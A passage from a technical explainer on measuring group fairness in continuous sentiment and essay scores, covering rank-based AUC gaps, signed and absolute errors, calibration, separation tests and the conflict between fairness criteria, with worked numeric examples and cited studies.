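The two groups' curves can be identical even when every score in one group is too low. Suppose a system subtracts 0.1 from every score in one group. The group's texts stay in the same order, so its curve doesn't change. But when the same threshold applies to both groups, fewer of that group's texts pass. The two groups reach the same point on their curves at different thresholds. The 0.016 therefore means that COMPAS separates reoffenders from others about equally well within each group, but one group could still be at a large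 disadvantage.

In the census example, the curves showed the wrong group at an advantage. The difference between them was 98% in women's favour, but at every threshold, women who earned more than $50,000 were less likely than men who did to score high enough.

Separating gaps by which group they disadvantage also helps to judge corrections. On German credit data, a model that used applicants' sex had an average true positive gap of 0.083, almost all of it against women. Removing sex from the inputs reduced the gap to 0.048, with 93% of it in women's favour. The second gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.32), so this is weak evidence that the correction overshot, but the unsigned gap alone would have shown only an improvement. All three researchers work for SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with an interest in how regulators audit scores. Their code and data sets are public.

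### Comparing texts two at a time

Ranks also allow comparisons between pairs of texts. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, propose five measures based on such comparisons for classifiers that score how toxic a comment is. They compare comments that mention a group with all other comments, which they call the background.

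Three of the measures are AUCs, which give the probability that a positive text scores higher than a negative one. The two texts can come from the same set or from different sets. The other two measures, the average equality gaps, compare texts with the same label. In the table, group B is the group of interest and group A is the background. As before, the texts with the two lowest true scores in each group are labeled negative.

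| Measure | Probability | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Positive text from B outscores negative text from B | 1.0 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Positive text from A outscores negative text from B | 1.0 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Positive text from B outscores negative text from A | 1.0 |
| Negative average equality gap | Negative text from B outscores negative text from A, minus 1/2 | −0.5 |
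| Positive average equality gap | Positive text from B outscores positive text from A, minus 1/2 | +0.5 |

All three AUCs are perfect, because every positive text outscores every negative one. They detect a bias only if it is large enough to put texts from opposite classes in the wrong order, which would prevent any single threshold from working for both groups. The average equality gaps detect smaller shifts, and here both have the most extreme value possible. (Borkan and colleagues give several formulas for the average equality gap, and one of them has the opposite sign. Their results follow the version in the table.)

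The average equality gap doesn't measure the size of a shift. Both gaps here are 0.5 away from zero, although the distance between the groups is 0.21 for negative texts and 0.09 for positive ones. The gaps would still be 0.5 away from zero if every score in one group were only a thousandth higher than every score in the other.

Together the measures can show what kind of bias a system has. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, on about 77,000 template sentences. In the earlier version, the BPSN AUC for sentences with the word "homosexual" was 0.43. This means that when a harmless sentence with that word was compared with a toxic sentence without it, the harmless one got the lower toxicity score less than half the time. The other two AUCs were 0.98 and 1.0, so the classifier could still tell harmless from toxic sentences when both contained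 the word, but it scored such sentences too high.

After the developers added harmless examples to the training data, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91, but the negative average equality gap only fell from 0.50 to 0.45. A harmless sentence with the word still outscored a harmless sentence without it about 95% of the time. The retraining reduced the shift enough to prevent most confusion with toxic sentences but did not remove it. This may be good enough for a forum that deletes comments above a well-chosen threshold, but it would not be for one that displays the least toxic comments first.

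Each measure treats toxic and non-toxic comments separately, so none depends on how many toxic comments each group's sample contains. In the researchers' collection of 1.8 million online comments, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality, so even a perfect classifier would fail a test of whether scores are independent of group.

### When the rank gap is zero

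If readers label all eight texts as negative, only the negative average equality gap applies. Each of group A's four texts scores higher than two of group B's, so group A has the higher score in 8 of the 16 possible comparisons and the gap is 1/2 − 8/16 = 0. The distributions still differ, with a distance of 0.15.

As with the score gap, the differences cancel out. Every text in group A scores above group B's two low-scoring texts and below its two high-scoring ones, so both groups have an average rank of 4.5. A value of zero means only that a random text from one group is as likely to score above a random text from the other as below it. Borkan and colleagues write that it means the two distributions have identical means, but in this example the means are 0.43 and 0.37.

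In one of the researchers' simulations, a group's scores are more spread out than the background's but have the same averages, and the scores of positive and negative texts don't overlap. All five measures stay close to their ideal values, so the researchers advise anyone who considers this kind of difference harmful to use a more sensitive measure.

One candidate is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two groups at any threshold. In the eight-text example it is 0.50, which occurs at thresholds between 0.20 and 0.30 and between 0.52 and 0.56. It suits an auditor who worries that an operator will happen to choose the worst threshold, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it. But it is the same whether that gap covers half the scale or a small part of it.

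*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes training a classifier to guess each case's group from the system's outputs. If the classifier's AUC on new cases is reliably above 0.5, the outputs depend on the group. With enough texts distributed like the eight in the example, the classifier could learn that middling scores come from group A and extreme ones from group B, a pattern that the average equality gap can't detect. However, the AUC measures how easily the groups can be told apart, not how far apart their scores are.

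All these measures, whether they use scores or ranks, ignore differences in true sentiment within a class. Suppose the system reversed the order of group B's scores, giving 0.62 to the text with a true score of 0.15 and 0.10 to the text with a true score of 0.45. If readers had labeled all eight texts as negative, none of the measures would change, even though the system would now give group B's most negative text the group's highest score.

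## What replaces error rates when the true sentiment is continuous?

An auditor can only detect that a system has scored a group's texts in the wrong order by comparing each text's score with its true score. When both scores are continuous, the simplest comparison is the signed error, which is the predicted score minus the true score. Over-predictions (positive errors) and under-predictions (negative errors) are the closest equivalents of false positives and false negatives.

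Mean signed and absolute errors are closely related to error rates, as the two-class case shows. If a positive label counts as 1 and a negative label as 0, a false positive is an error of +1 and a false negative an error of −1. The older customers' 20 restaurant reviews had six false positives and one false negative, so the mean signed error is (6 − 1)/20 = 0.25. The mean absolute error is 7/20 = 0.35, which is one minus the accuracy of 0.65. The main difference from error rates is the denominator. A false positive rate divides by the number of truly negative reviews, while a mean error divides by the number of all reviews and so doesn't require deciding which ones are truly negative.

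### Four statistics for the eight texts

| True score | Error, group A | Error, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| 0.35 | +0.13 | +0.21 |
| 0.45 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

Auditors can summarise these errors with the formulas below, where eᵢ is the signed error on text i and n is the number of texts in the group.

| Statistic | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
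| Mean signed error | (1/n) Σ eᵢ | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| Mean absolute error | (1/n) Σ \|eᵢ\| | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Root mean squared error | √((1/n) Σ eᵢ²) | 0.135 | 0.140 |
| Correlation with the true score | Pearson's r | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On average, the system overrates both groups, and group A by more. Their mean signed errors differ by 0.06, which equals the score gap because the two groups have the same true scores. In general, the gap in mean signed error is the score gap minus the gap in true scores. If group A's texts were 0.06 more positive on average, the two groups would have the same mean signed error despite the score gap.

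Over-predictions and under-predictions cancel in the mean signed error, so it helps to average them separately, as auditors do when they report false positive and false negative rates. Group A has a mean over-prediction of 0.13 and no under-prediction. Group B has a mean over-prediction of 0.095 and a mean under-prediction of 0.025. Subtracting mean under-prediction from mean over-prediction gives the mean signed error, and adding them gives the mean absolute error.

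If the system reversed the order of group B's scores, the mean signed error would still be 0.07. But the mean absolute error would rise from 0.12 to 0.32, and the correlation would fall to −0.96.

### Why absolute and squared errors disagree

The system's mean absolute error is slightly higher for group A, but its root mean squared error is slightly higher for group B. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so an error of 0.20 counts four times as much as one of 0.10 rather than twice. Group A's errors are all moderate, while group B has two small errors and two large ones, including the largest in either group, 0.21.

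The choice between absolute and squared error depends on how harm grows with the size of an error. If one error of 0.20 does as much harm as two of 0.10, the absolute error is the right measure. If large errors do disproportionate harm, for example because staff can correct for small ones, the squared error is better. Neither difference between the groups means much with only eight texts. Of the 70 ways to divide the texts into two groups of four, 62 give a difference in mean absolute error at least as large as the observed 0.01.

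The mean squared error is the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors. For group A, the squared mean error makes up 92% of the total, so the problem is almost entirely a constant shift. Subtracting 0.13 from each of group A's scores would reduce its root mean squared error from 0.135 to 0.037. For group B, the squared mean error makes up only 25%, and subtracting 0.07 from each score would reduce the root mean squared error only from 0.140 to 0.121. However, to correct the groups separately, the operator needs to know which group each text belongs to.

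The correlation does not reveal most of these differences, because adding a constant to a group's scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it. When the true score rises by 0.10, group A's score rises by about 0.07 on average and group B's by about 0.19, yet the two correlations are almost equal. A low correlation in one group is a warning sign, but similar correlations do not show that the system treats the groups alike.

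### Errors in different parts of the scale

Two groups can have similar mean absolute errors and still have a large disparity between them. In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) imagine a financial firm that gives its clients risk scores and loses more by mistaking high-risk clients for low-risk ones than by the reverse. Two groups of clients have the same mean absolute error, but one group's errors are larger among high-risk clients.

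The eight texts have the same problem.

| Texts | Mean absolute error, group A | Mean absolute error, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Two lowest true scores | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Two highest true scores | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| All four | 0.13 | 0.12 |

A support desk looking for the angriest messages would serve group A much worse, and a shop looking for its best reviews would serve group B worse.

Germino and colleagues have a domain expert rate how much each true value matters, from 0 to 1. For every cut-off on that rating, the auditor takes the texts whose true values are rated at least that high, calculates each group's mean squared error, and subtracts the lowest from the highest. The final measure is the average of these differences over all cut-offs. The groups are combinations of traits, such as race and sex. In their test on COMPAS data, the difference in error by race was near zero overall but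 not among women.

Average errors can also differ between groups when a system treats equally positive texts identically. Suppose a system gives every text a score of 0.25 plus half its true score, whoever wrote it. If one group's texts have an average true score of 0.30 and another's 0.70, their average predicted scores are 0.40 and 0.60. The mean signed errors are +0.10 and −0.10, although separation holds exactly. A pollster using these scores would still underestimate how much the groups' opinions differ. But an auditor has to compare texts with the same true score to test whether the system treats equally positive texts differently.

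### How essay graders check for bias

Automated essay scoring has the same problem, since it also gives texts a number that human raters can check. According to *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), fairness checks often use the standardised mean difference, which is a group's mean machine score minus its mean human score, divided by a standard deviation so that results from tests with different scales can be compared. The paper notes that many groups are too small for a reliable estimate.

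The result depends on which standard deviation is used. For the eight texts, dividing by the standard deviation of the true scores gives 1.16 for group A and 0.63 for group B. Dividing by one that combines the variances of the true and predicted scores gives 1.32 and 0.40. Group B looks better on the second version only because the system spreads its predicted scores for that group too widely, which increases the divisor.

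Ch'ng and Chua (2026), in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, examined such shifts using student essays scored from 1 to 6. They trained a small language model twice, once on the essays alone and once with details about each student, such as disability and ethnicity, added to the text. The added details made the model less accurate. They also increased its over-predictions, especially for some disadvantaged groups.

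| Students | Mean human score | Mean signed error, essay only | Mean signed error, essay and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disability | 2.36 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Without a disability | 3.03 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| English language learners | 2.51 | +0.14 | +0.31 |
| Other students, by language status | 3.03 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 2.77 | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| Not economically disadvantaged | 3.17 | +0.11 | +0.22 |

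(Readers of such studies should check the signs. Ch'ng and Chua label the essay-only shift as human minus predicted score, but the numbers are predicted minus human. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (2025) really does subtract the predicted score from the human one, so its positive values mean under-prediction.)

Ch'ng and Chua conclude that the added details made the model favour historically marginalised groups. The table is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the model pulls scores towards the middle. In each of the three pairs, the group with the lower human scores has the larger over-prediction, as would happen with any system that does this. Ch'ng and Chua suggest this explanation themselves for the essay-only model. A less accurate model may pull scores further towards the middle.

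They also ran 19 significance tests on whether errors tended to be higher in one group than in another. The essay-only model passed 15 and the other model passed 12. Even if no groups differed, about one failure would be likely by chance. Three of the essay-only model's four failures were in comparisons of students in the category "two or more races/other" with White, Black or Hispanic students. The model overrated the first group by 0.02 points on average and the others by 0.13 or 0.14, so the group that stood out had the most accurate mean score.

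*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2025) develops another significance test for gaps in mean error. The test finds the smallest change to the data that would make the model fair, then checks whether chance could explain a change of that size. On synthetic data, it raised fewer false alarms than tests that shuffle the group labels.

### Comparing essays with the same human score

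Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, came closer to testing separation. He used a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. The public data give the human scores only as low, medium or high, but the model scored in half-point steps up to 5. Within each of the three human score bands, Gayed compared the model's scores for writers whose first language was European (French, German, Italian or Spanish) with its scores for writers whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

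| Human score | European minus East Asian mean |
|---|---|
| Low (1.0–2.0) | +0.21 |
| Medium (2.5–3.5) | +0.33 |
| High (4.0–5.0) | +0.30 |

Overall accuracy barely showed this. The model put 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays in the right band, but it was right about only 64% of the German speakers' medium essays, compared with 92% of the Japanese speakers'. For high essays, the figures were 86% and 52%. A model that scores German speakers' essays higher than Japanese speakers' essays of the same quality would produce this pattern, because it would misplace more German speakers' essays near the upper edge of a band and more Japanese speakers' essays near the lower edge.

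Gayed acknowledges that the bands are too wide to settle the matter. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' medium essays may also have been better on average. Suppose that 10% of one group's medium essays deserved 2.5, 30% deserved 3.0 and 60% deserved 3.5, and the shares in another group were 30%, 40% and 30%. The groups' true averages would differ by 0.25, which is most of the observed gap. Gayed ruled out one other explanation, that the model gave higher scores to speakers of the languages most common in its training data. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of training essays, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

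Auditors who have exact human scores can use three measures that Loukina, Madnani and Zechner proposed in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*. Each measure is the share of variance that group membership explains in a regression.

- Overall score accuracy uses the squared errors. In the eight-text example, the group explains 0.2% of their variance.
- Overall score difference uses the signed errors, and the group explains 10%.
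- Conditional score difference also uses the signed errors, but first accounts for the human score.

*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) used all three to compare scoring models. (It calls the quantity behind the second measure the absolute error, but since it wants to keep the sign, it must mean the signed error.)

The third measure is the closest to separation. Adding the group to a regression that already includes the true score explains another 10% of the variance in the errors on the eight texts. But this assumes that the difference between groups is the same at every true score, which misses most of the disparity. The model overrates group A's most negative texts and group B's more positive ones, so letting the difference change steadily along the scale explains a further 51%.

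### Penalties and caps for training

Developers can also use error measures to train fairer systems. Berk and colleagues add a fairness penalty to the training objective, so training minimises prediction error plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much fairness counts. The penalty compares pairs of texts, one from each group, and gives more weight to pairs with similar true scores, so the scores don't have to match exactly.

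Let rᵢ and rⱼ be the two predicted scores, yᵢ and yⱼ the true scores, and d(yᵢ, yⱼ) the weight. Berk and colleagues offer two main penalties:

- Individual penalty: the average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)² over all pairs.
- Group penalty: the square of the average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The individual penalty squares each difference before averaging, so positive and negative differences don't cancel. In the group penalty, which squares the average difference, a pair in which group A's text scores higher can offset a pair in which group B's does. Suppose that, in the eight-text example, only pairs with identical true scores count. The four differences are 0.20, 0.22, −0.08 and −0.10, so the individual penalty is 0.0262 and the group penalty is 0.06² = 0.0036. Adding 0.06 to all of group B's scores would remove the group penalty but reduce the individual penalty only to 0.0226.

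Berk and colleagues point out that both penalties are zero for a model that gives every text the same score. With their weights, a perfect model generally still has a small individual penalty, because pairs with slightly different true scores count. Setting λ too high therefore produces a useless model.

The researchers calculated how much the mean squared error rises when the fairness penalty must fall to a given fraction of its original value, using six datasets that included crime rates, prison sentences and loan defaults. On some datasets the error barely rose, while on others it rose steadily as the limit tightened. The individual penalty usually raised the error more than the group penalty did. None of the datasets involved sentiment, and the increases varied so much that they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a sentiment system would lose.

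*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) measures unfairness as the gap between two groups' mean squared errors. But a model trained to close this gap can do so by getting worse for the group it predicts more accurately.

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, avoid this by capping the error instead of equalising it. Their criterion, bounded group loss, requires every group's average loss to stay at or below a level ζ:

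E[ℓ(Y, R) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a,

where ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared error. The training method alternates between two steps. It trains an ordinary model on weighted data, then adjusts the weights to emphasise groups whose loss exceeds the cap. The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. If the method finds no mixture that meets the cap, Agarwal and colleagues suggest collecting more data on the group that fails, or finding more informative features for it.

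Whether a group meets the cap depends on the choice of loss. In the eight-text example, group A fails and group B passes with a limit of 0.125 on the mean absolute error, but the results reverse with a limit of 0.019 on the mean squared error (0.0183 for A and 0.0195 for B). A cap also permits large differences between groups below the limit, and it ignores direction, so a system could overrate one group and underrate another by the same amount. It suits an organisation that wants to guarantee a minimum quality of service for everyone. The paper's main experiments test a different constraint, independence, so they don't show how well the cap works in practice.

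*FairMT* (2025) proposes a compromise that penalises only the groups whose error exceeds that of the best-served group. Germino and colleagues' training method follows the same principle. Both push the model to improve its predictions for the worse-served groups without rewarding it for making the best-served group's predictions worse.

### Testing separation by guessing the group

None of these averages fully tests separation. Steinberg and colleagues found a way to do so without estimating the density of predicted scores at each true score. If separation holds, the predicted score gives no information about a text's group beyond what the true score gives. So the auditor trains two classifiers to predict the group, one from the true score alone and one from both scores. If the second predicts better, the system violates separation.

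Let ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ) be the probability that the first classifier gives to text i's actual group, and ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, rᵢ) the probability from the second. The extra information in the predicted scores is approximately

I = (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, rᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)].

Dividing by the uncertainty that remains when only the true score is known,

H = −(1/n) Σ log ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ),

gives a scale on which 0 means that separation holds and 1 means that the two scores together reveal the group completely. For example, if the first classifier gave every text's actual group a probability of 0.5 and the second gave it 0.8, then I would be log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, H would be 0.69, and the result would be 0.68.

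The researchers tried this on four simulations of 1,000 cases each. True values ran from −10 to 10, and each prediction was the true value plus random noise.

| Simulation | Group guessed from true value | Group guessed from both | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 50% | 50% | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Predictions shifted for one group | 50% | 99% | 0.271 | 0.890 | 0.847 |
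| True values shifted for one group | 69% | 99% | −0.015 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Predictions more spread out for one group | 50% | 76% | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.258 |

The percentages are accuracies averaged over the two groups, so 50% is no better than chance. The paper's table appears to swap the accuracies for guessing the group from the true value and from the prediction, so the version here follows the paper's text and other results. The slightly negative values are estimation errors. Independence and sufficiency have similar formulas. Independence is measured by how much the predictions alone reveal about the group, and sufficiency by how much the true values add to what the predictions reveal.

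In the third simulation, one group's true values are higher, but both groups' predictions have the same distribution. Independence holds, so a comparison of score distributions would show no difference. Separation fails because the two groups get different predictions at any true value.

In the fourth simulation, the groups' mean predictions are equal at every true value, so comparing means does not reveal the violation. But one group's predictions are more scattered. The second classifier can use this, because a prediction far from the true value is more likely to come from that group. The separation measure is 0.324. Comparing mean absolute errors would also reveal the difference, but it would not show whether the cause was greater scatter or a shift.

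Like the classifier test of independence described earlier, the measure doesn't show how much the scores differ. If thousands of texts followed the pattern of the eight exactly, the second classifier would never be wrong and the measure would be 1. It would also be 1 if the groups' scores differed by a consistent 0.001 at every true score. An auditor should therefore report it alongside the errors in the scores.

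A value near zero is harder to interpret, because either the system may be fair or the classifiers may be poor. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and Xi and colleagues object that the extra models can add errors and biases. The method also relies on the smoothness assumption described earlier, since the classifiers have to learn from texts with nearby true scores. Plotting predicted against true scores for each group is a sensible check.

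Steinberg and colleagues also tested Berk and colleagues' group penalty on violent crime data from 1,994 American communities. With little penalty, a linear model predicted more violent crime in majority-Black communities than in others with the same recorded rate. A stronger penalty reduced the violation of separation, but partly by pulling all the predictions towards the average, and the model became less accurate.

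The original method works only with distinct groups. Xi and Yu extended it to continuous traits such as age by replacing the classifiers with models that estimate the trait's probability density. An auditor could then test whether sentiment scores depend on a writer's exact age without dividing writers into younger and older groups.

### What open toolkits compute

General fairness toolkits offer little help when the true values are continuous. All four separation measures that Smith and colleagues list for their package require true labels with two classes. *Common fairness metrics*, a page in the version 0.9 documentation for the widely used Python toolkit Fairlearn, defines demographic parity for regression, but says that the toolkit's function for measuring it works only for classification. The page defines equalized odds using true and false positive rates.

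RSMTool, open essay-scoring software from the testing organisation ETS, is more suitable. It uses numeric human and system scores to calculate the three measures that Loukina and colleagues proposed. An auditor could use the same code for sentiment by replacing the essay raters' scores with the annotators' scores. A spreadsheet is enough to calculate the mean signed, absolute and squared errors for each group.

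## Does the same score mean the same thing for each group?

Error measures start from the true score, but people who use a sentiment system see only the score it gives. A manager who reads that a message scored 0.30 may want to know how positive such messages really are, and whether the answer depends on who wrote them. Under calibration by group, it does not:

E[true score | score = s, group = a] = s for every score s and every group a.

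Texts with a score of 0.30 must have an average true score of 0.30 in both group A and group B. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) derives this requirement from the better-known one for yes-or-no labels, in which a share s of the cases with score s must be positive.

### Calibration and sufficiency

Calibration requires only that the average true score of texts with a given predicted score equal that score, while sufficiency requires the whole distribution of their true scores to be the same for each group. Suppose every group A text with a predicted score of 0.60 also has a true score of 0.60, but half of the group B texts with that prediction have a true score of 0.40 and half have 0.80. The prediction is calibrated for both groups, but it is off by 0.20 for every one of these group B texts. When the truth is yes or no, comparing averages is enough, as it is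 for separation.

Sufficiency is less strict than calibration in one respect, because the score doesn't have to equal the average true score. If a calibrated system halved all its scores, a score of 0.30 would correspond to an average true score of 0.60 in both groups. Garg and colleagues point out that a suitable transformation of the scores restores calibration in such cases. The operator can apply the same transformation to everyone, without knowing who wrote a text.

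A system can be calibrated over all texts without being calibrated within each group. As *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) explains, it can underrate one set of cases and offset this by overrating the rest. The same can happen inside a group, so a system might be calibrated for women and for older people but underrate older women. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration in every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. The list has to be limited, because if every text counted as a group, only a perfect system would pass.

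### Bins and regression lines

Auditors usually have to sort the texts into bins, as they do when they test separation, but here they sort by predicted score. In the eight-text example, one cut at 0.45 gives two bins.

| Scores | Group A, mean score | Group A, mean true score | Group B, mean score | Group B, mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Above 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

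Comparing each group's true scores with its own predicted scores shows that, in the lower bin, the system overrates group A by 0.16 on average and underrates group B by 0.05. An auditor who compared only the true scores would miss these errors, because the true scores show no difference between the groups in either bin. The lower bin combines predicted scores of 0.30 and 0.42 for group A with 0.10 and 0.20 for group B. Bins 0.10 wide would reduce this mixing, but only the one from 0.50 to 0.60 would contain texts from both groups, one from each.

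Small bins can also make a well-calibrated system look poorly calibrated. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated and true scores scatter around its predictions with a standard deviation of 0.15. By chance, the average true score will typically differ from the average prediction by about 0.012 in a bin of 100 texts and by about 0.06 in a bin of four. If one group has 1,000 texts and another has 40, each spread evenly over ten bins, the system will appear five times as badly calibrated for the smaller group.

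Becker and colleagues found a calibration difference of 0.291 between men and women in a model trained on 1,000 German credit records, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). In a similar model trained on 32,561 American census records, a difference of only 0.052 was significant (p < 0.01). If an auditor ranked the two models by the size of this difference, the ranking might mostly reflect their sample sizes.

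*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) defines a squared calibration error that auditors can calculate separately for each group. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes how to train calibrated predictors without bins, and its method applies to true values anywhere between 0 and 1.

A simpler alternative to bins is to fit a regression line for each group that predicts the true score from the system's score. For the eight texts, the lines are:

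- Group A: true score ≈ −0.26 + 1.30 × score
- Group B: true score ≈ 0.12 + 0.48 × score

If the scores were calibrated, both lines would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Instead, a score of 0.30 corresponds to a true score of about 0.13 in group A and 0.27 in group B. The lines cross near 0.46, and above that point the same score corresponds to a more positive text in group A. Fitting a line uses all of a group's texts, which helps when the group is small, but it can miss a curved relationship.

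### What educational testers worked out first

The regression check comes from a definition of bias in educational tests that T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service proposed in 1968. Testers fit one regression line to all students, predicting a later result such as college grades from the test score. The test is biased for a group if the line consistently predicts too high or too low for the group's members. Cleary thought the word "unfair" fitted best when the predictions were too low.

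Cleary applied the definition to SAT scores and college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of bias. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. They also show that if the definition holds for every group and the variables are normally distributed, it is equivalent to sufficiency, a fairness criterion used in machine learning.

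Robert Thorndike remarked in 1971 that testers could also draw the line the other way, predicting the test score from the later result. This second line shows how the test treats people who turn out equally able, which is the question behind separation. In the same year Richard Darlington wrote both ideas as correlations, where ρ is a correlation, A is the group, R the score and Y the truth:

- Equal truth at equal scores: ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) / ρ(R, Y)
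- Equal scores at equal truth: ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) × ρ(R, Y)

Sufficiency requires that true sentiment not depend on group once the score is known, and separation requires that the score not depend on group once true sentiment is known. Suppose the variables are jointly normally distributed, and true sentiment correlates with group at 0.2 and with the score at 0.7. Sufficiency then requires the score to correlate with group at 0.29, while separation requires 0.14. Both conditions can hold only if the groups don't differ in true sentiment or the score follows true sentiment perfectly.

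### The conflict on a continuous scale

A constructed example shows how large the conflict is. Suppose true sentiment y is normally distributed on an unbounded scale, with variance 1 in each group and mean m of 0 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The system can't observe y directly and instead gets x = y + noise from the text, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of sentiment and group.

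Sentiment and noise vary equally, so on average half of any distance between x and the group's mean is noise. The best prediction for someone who knows the group is therefore

E[y | x, group] = m + (x − m)/2 = (x + m)/2.

If the system uses this as its score, the score is calibrated by group. It also satisfies sufficiency, because in both groups the true sentiment of texts with score s is normally distributed with mean s and variance 1/2. But texts with the same true sentiment y get different average scores in the two groups. Their x averages y in both groups, so their score averages (y + m)/2, which differs between the groups by 0.4/2 = 0.2 for every y.

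Suppose the system ignores the group and uses x itself as the score. Texts with true sentiment y then have normally distributed scores with mean y and variance 1 in both groups, so separation holds. But texts with the same score x have average true sentiment (x + m)/2, which again differs by 0.2 between the groups.

| Score used | Mean score when true sentiment is 1 | Mean true sentiment when the score is 1 |
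|---|---|---|
| (x + m)/2, uses the group | A: 0.5, B: 0.7 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| x, ignores the group | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 0.5, B: 0.7 |

If the noise has variance v, the gap is 0.4 × v/(1 + v). Reducing v from 1 to 0.25 shrinks the gap from 0.2 to 0.08, so the conflict is smaller when a system scores sentiment more accurately.

Ignoring the group reduces accuracy only slightly. When the groups are the same size, (x + 0.2)/2 is a sensible score that uses x alone, and its mean squared error is 0.51, against 0.50 for the calibrated score. But like other scores that pull towards the middle, it overrates the less positive group and underrates the other, in this case by an average of 0.1 each. A pollster would therefore do better with the calibrated score, while a support desk that has to rank individual messages has more reason to want equally angry writers treated equally.

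One compromise is to add only half the usual adjustment for the group. The resulting score, (x + m/2)/2 plus a constant, leaves a gap of 0.1 both at equal truth and at equal scores. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) argues for this kind of balance and objects to researchers who cite the conflict as a reason to abandon one of the two criteria.

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, study a similar model with the order reversed, so that the observed feature comes first and the outcome equals the feature's contribution plus noise. In their loan example, a credit rating comes before repayment. A prediction from the feature alone then satisfies sufficiency and violates separation. To achieve separation, the lender must adjust predictions by race and, if one group's ratings vary more than the other's, add random noise to that group's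 predictions. Baer and colleagues consider this perverse and reject separation as a general criterion, though they accept that separation makes sense when the observed features result from the outcome. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) shows that for some continuous data, no prediction satisfies separation without random noise.

Sentiment can fit either description. If the truth is what the writer felt, the words result from it, as in the constructed case. If the truth is an annotator's rating, the text comes first and the annotators add the noise. A system that always gave the score an average annotator would give could then still violate separation. The effect should be small when the ratings are reliable. The split-half correlation of 0.92 for the SemEval tweets implies a reliability of about 0.96 for the full set of annotations, so the gap would be roughly 4% of the difference between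 the groups' means. Baer and colleagues suggest comparing people who have the same predictable part of the outcome, rather than the same outcome. Nobody observes that part directly, but averaging more annotators' ratings gives a closer estimate of it.

### The same conflict for yes-or-no truths

The exceptions in the constructed case, no noise or equal means, match those in a theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved for two classes. A score can satisfy calibration by group and balance for both classes only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of positive cases.

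A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of a group's texts that are truly positive, n the average score of its negative texts and q the average score of its positive ones. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

p = (1 − p)n + pq.

In the restaurant example, half of the younger customers' reviews and a quarter of the older customers' were truly positive. If the scores are calibrated and negative reviews average 0.20 in both groups, positive reviews must average 0.80 for younger customers but only 0.40 for older ones. When groups have different shares of positive reviews, both averages can match across groups only if negative reviews average 0 and positive reviews average 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions (calibration and equal averages for negative and for positive reviews)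 only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' shares of positive reviews are nearly equal.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed the equivalent conflict for predicted labels. If positive labels are equally likely to be correct in two groups with different shares of positive cases, the false positive and false negative rates can't both match across the groups. Suppose 80% of positive labels are correct and the false negative rate is 0.20 in both groups of customers. The false positive rate must then be 0.20 for the younger customers and about 0.07 for the older ones.

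Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

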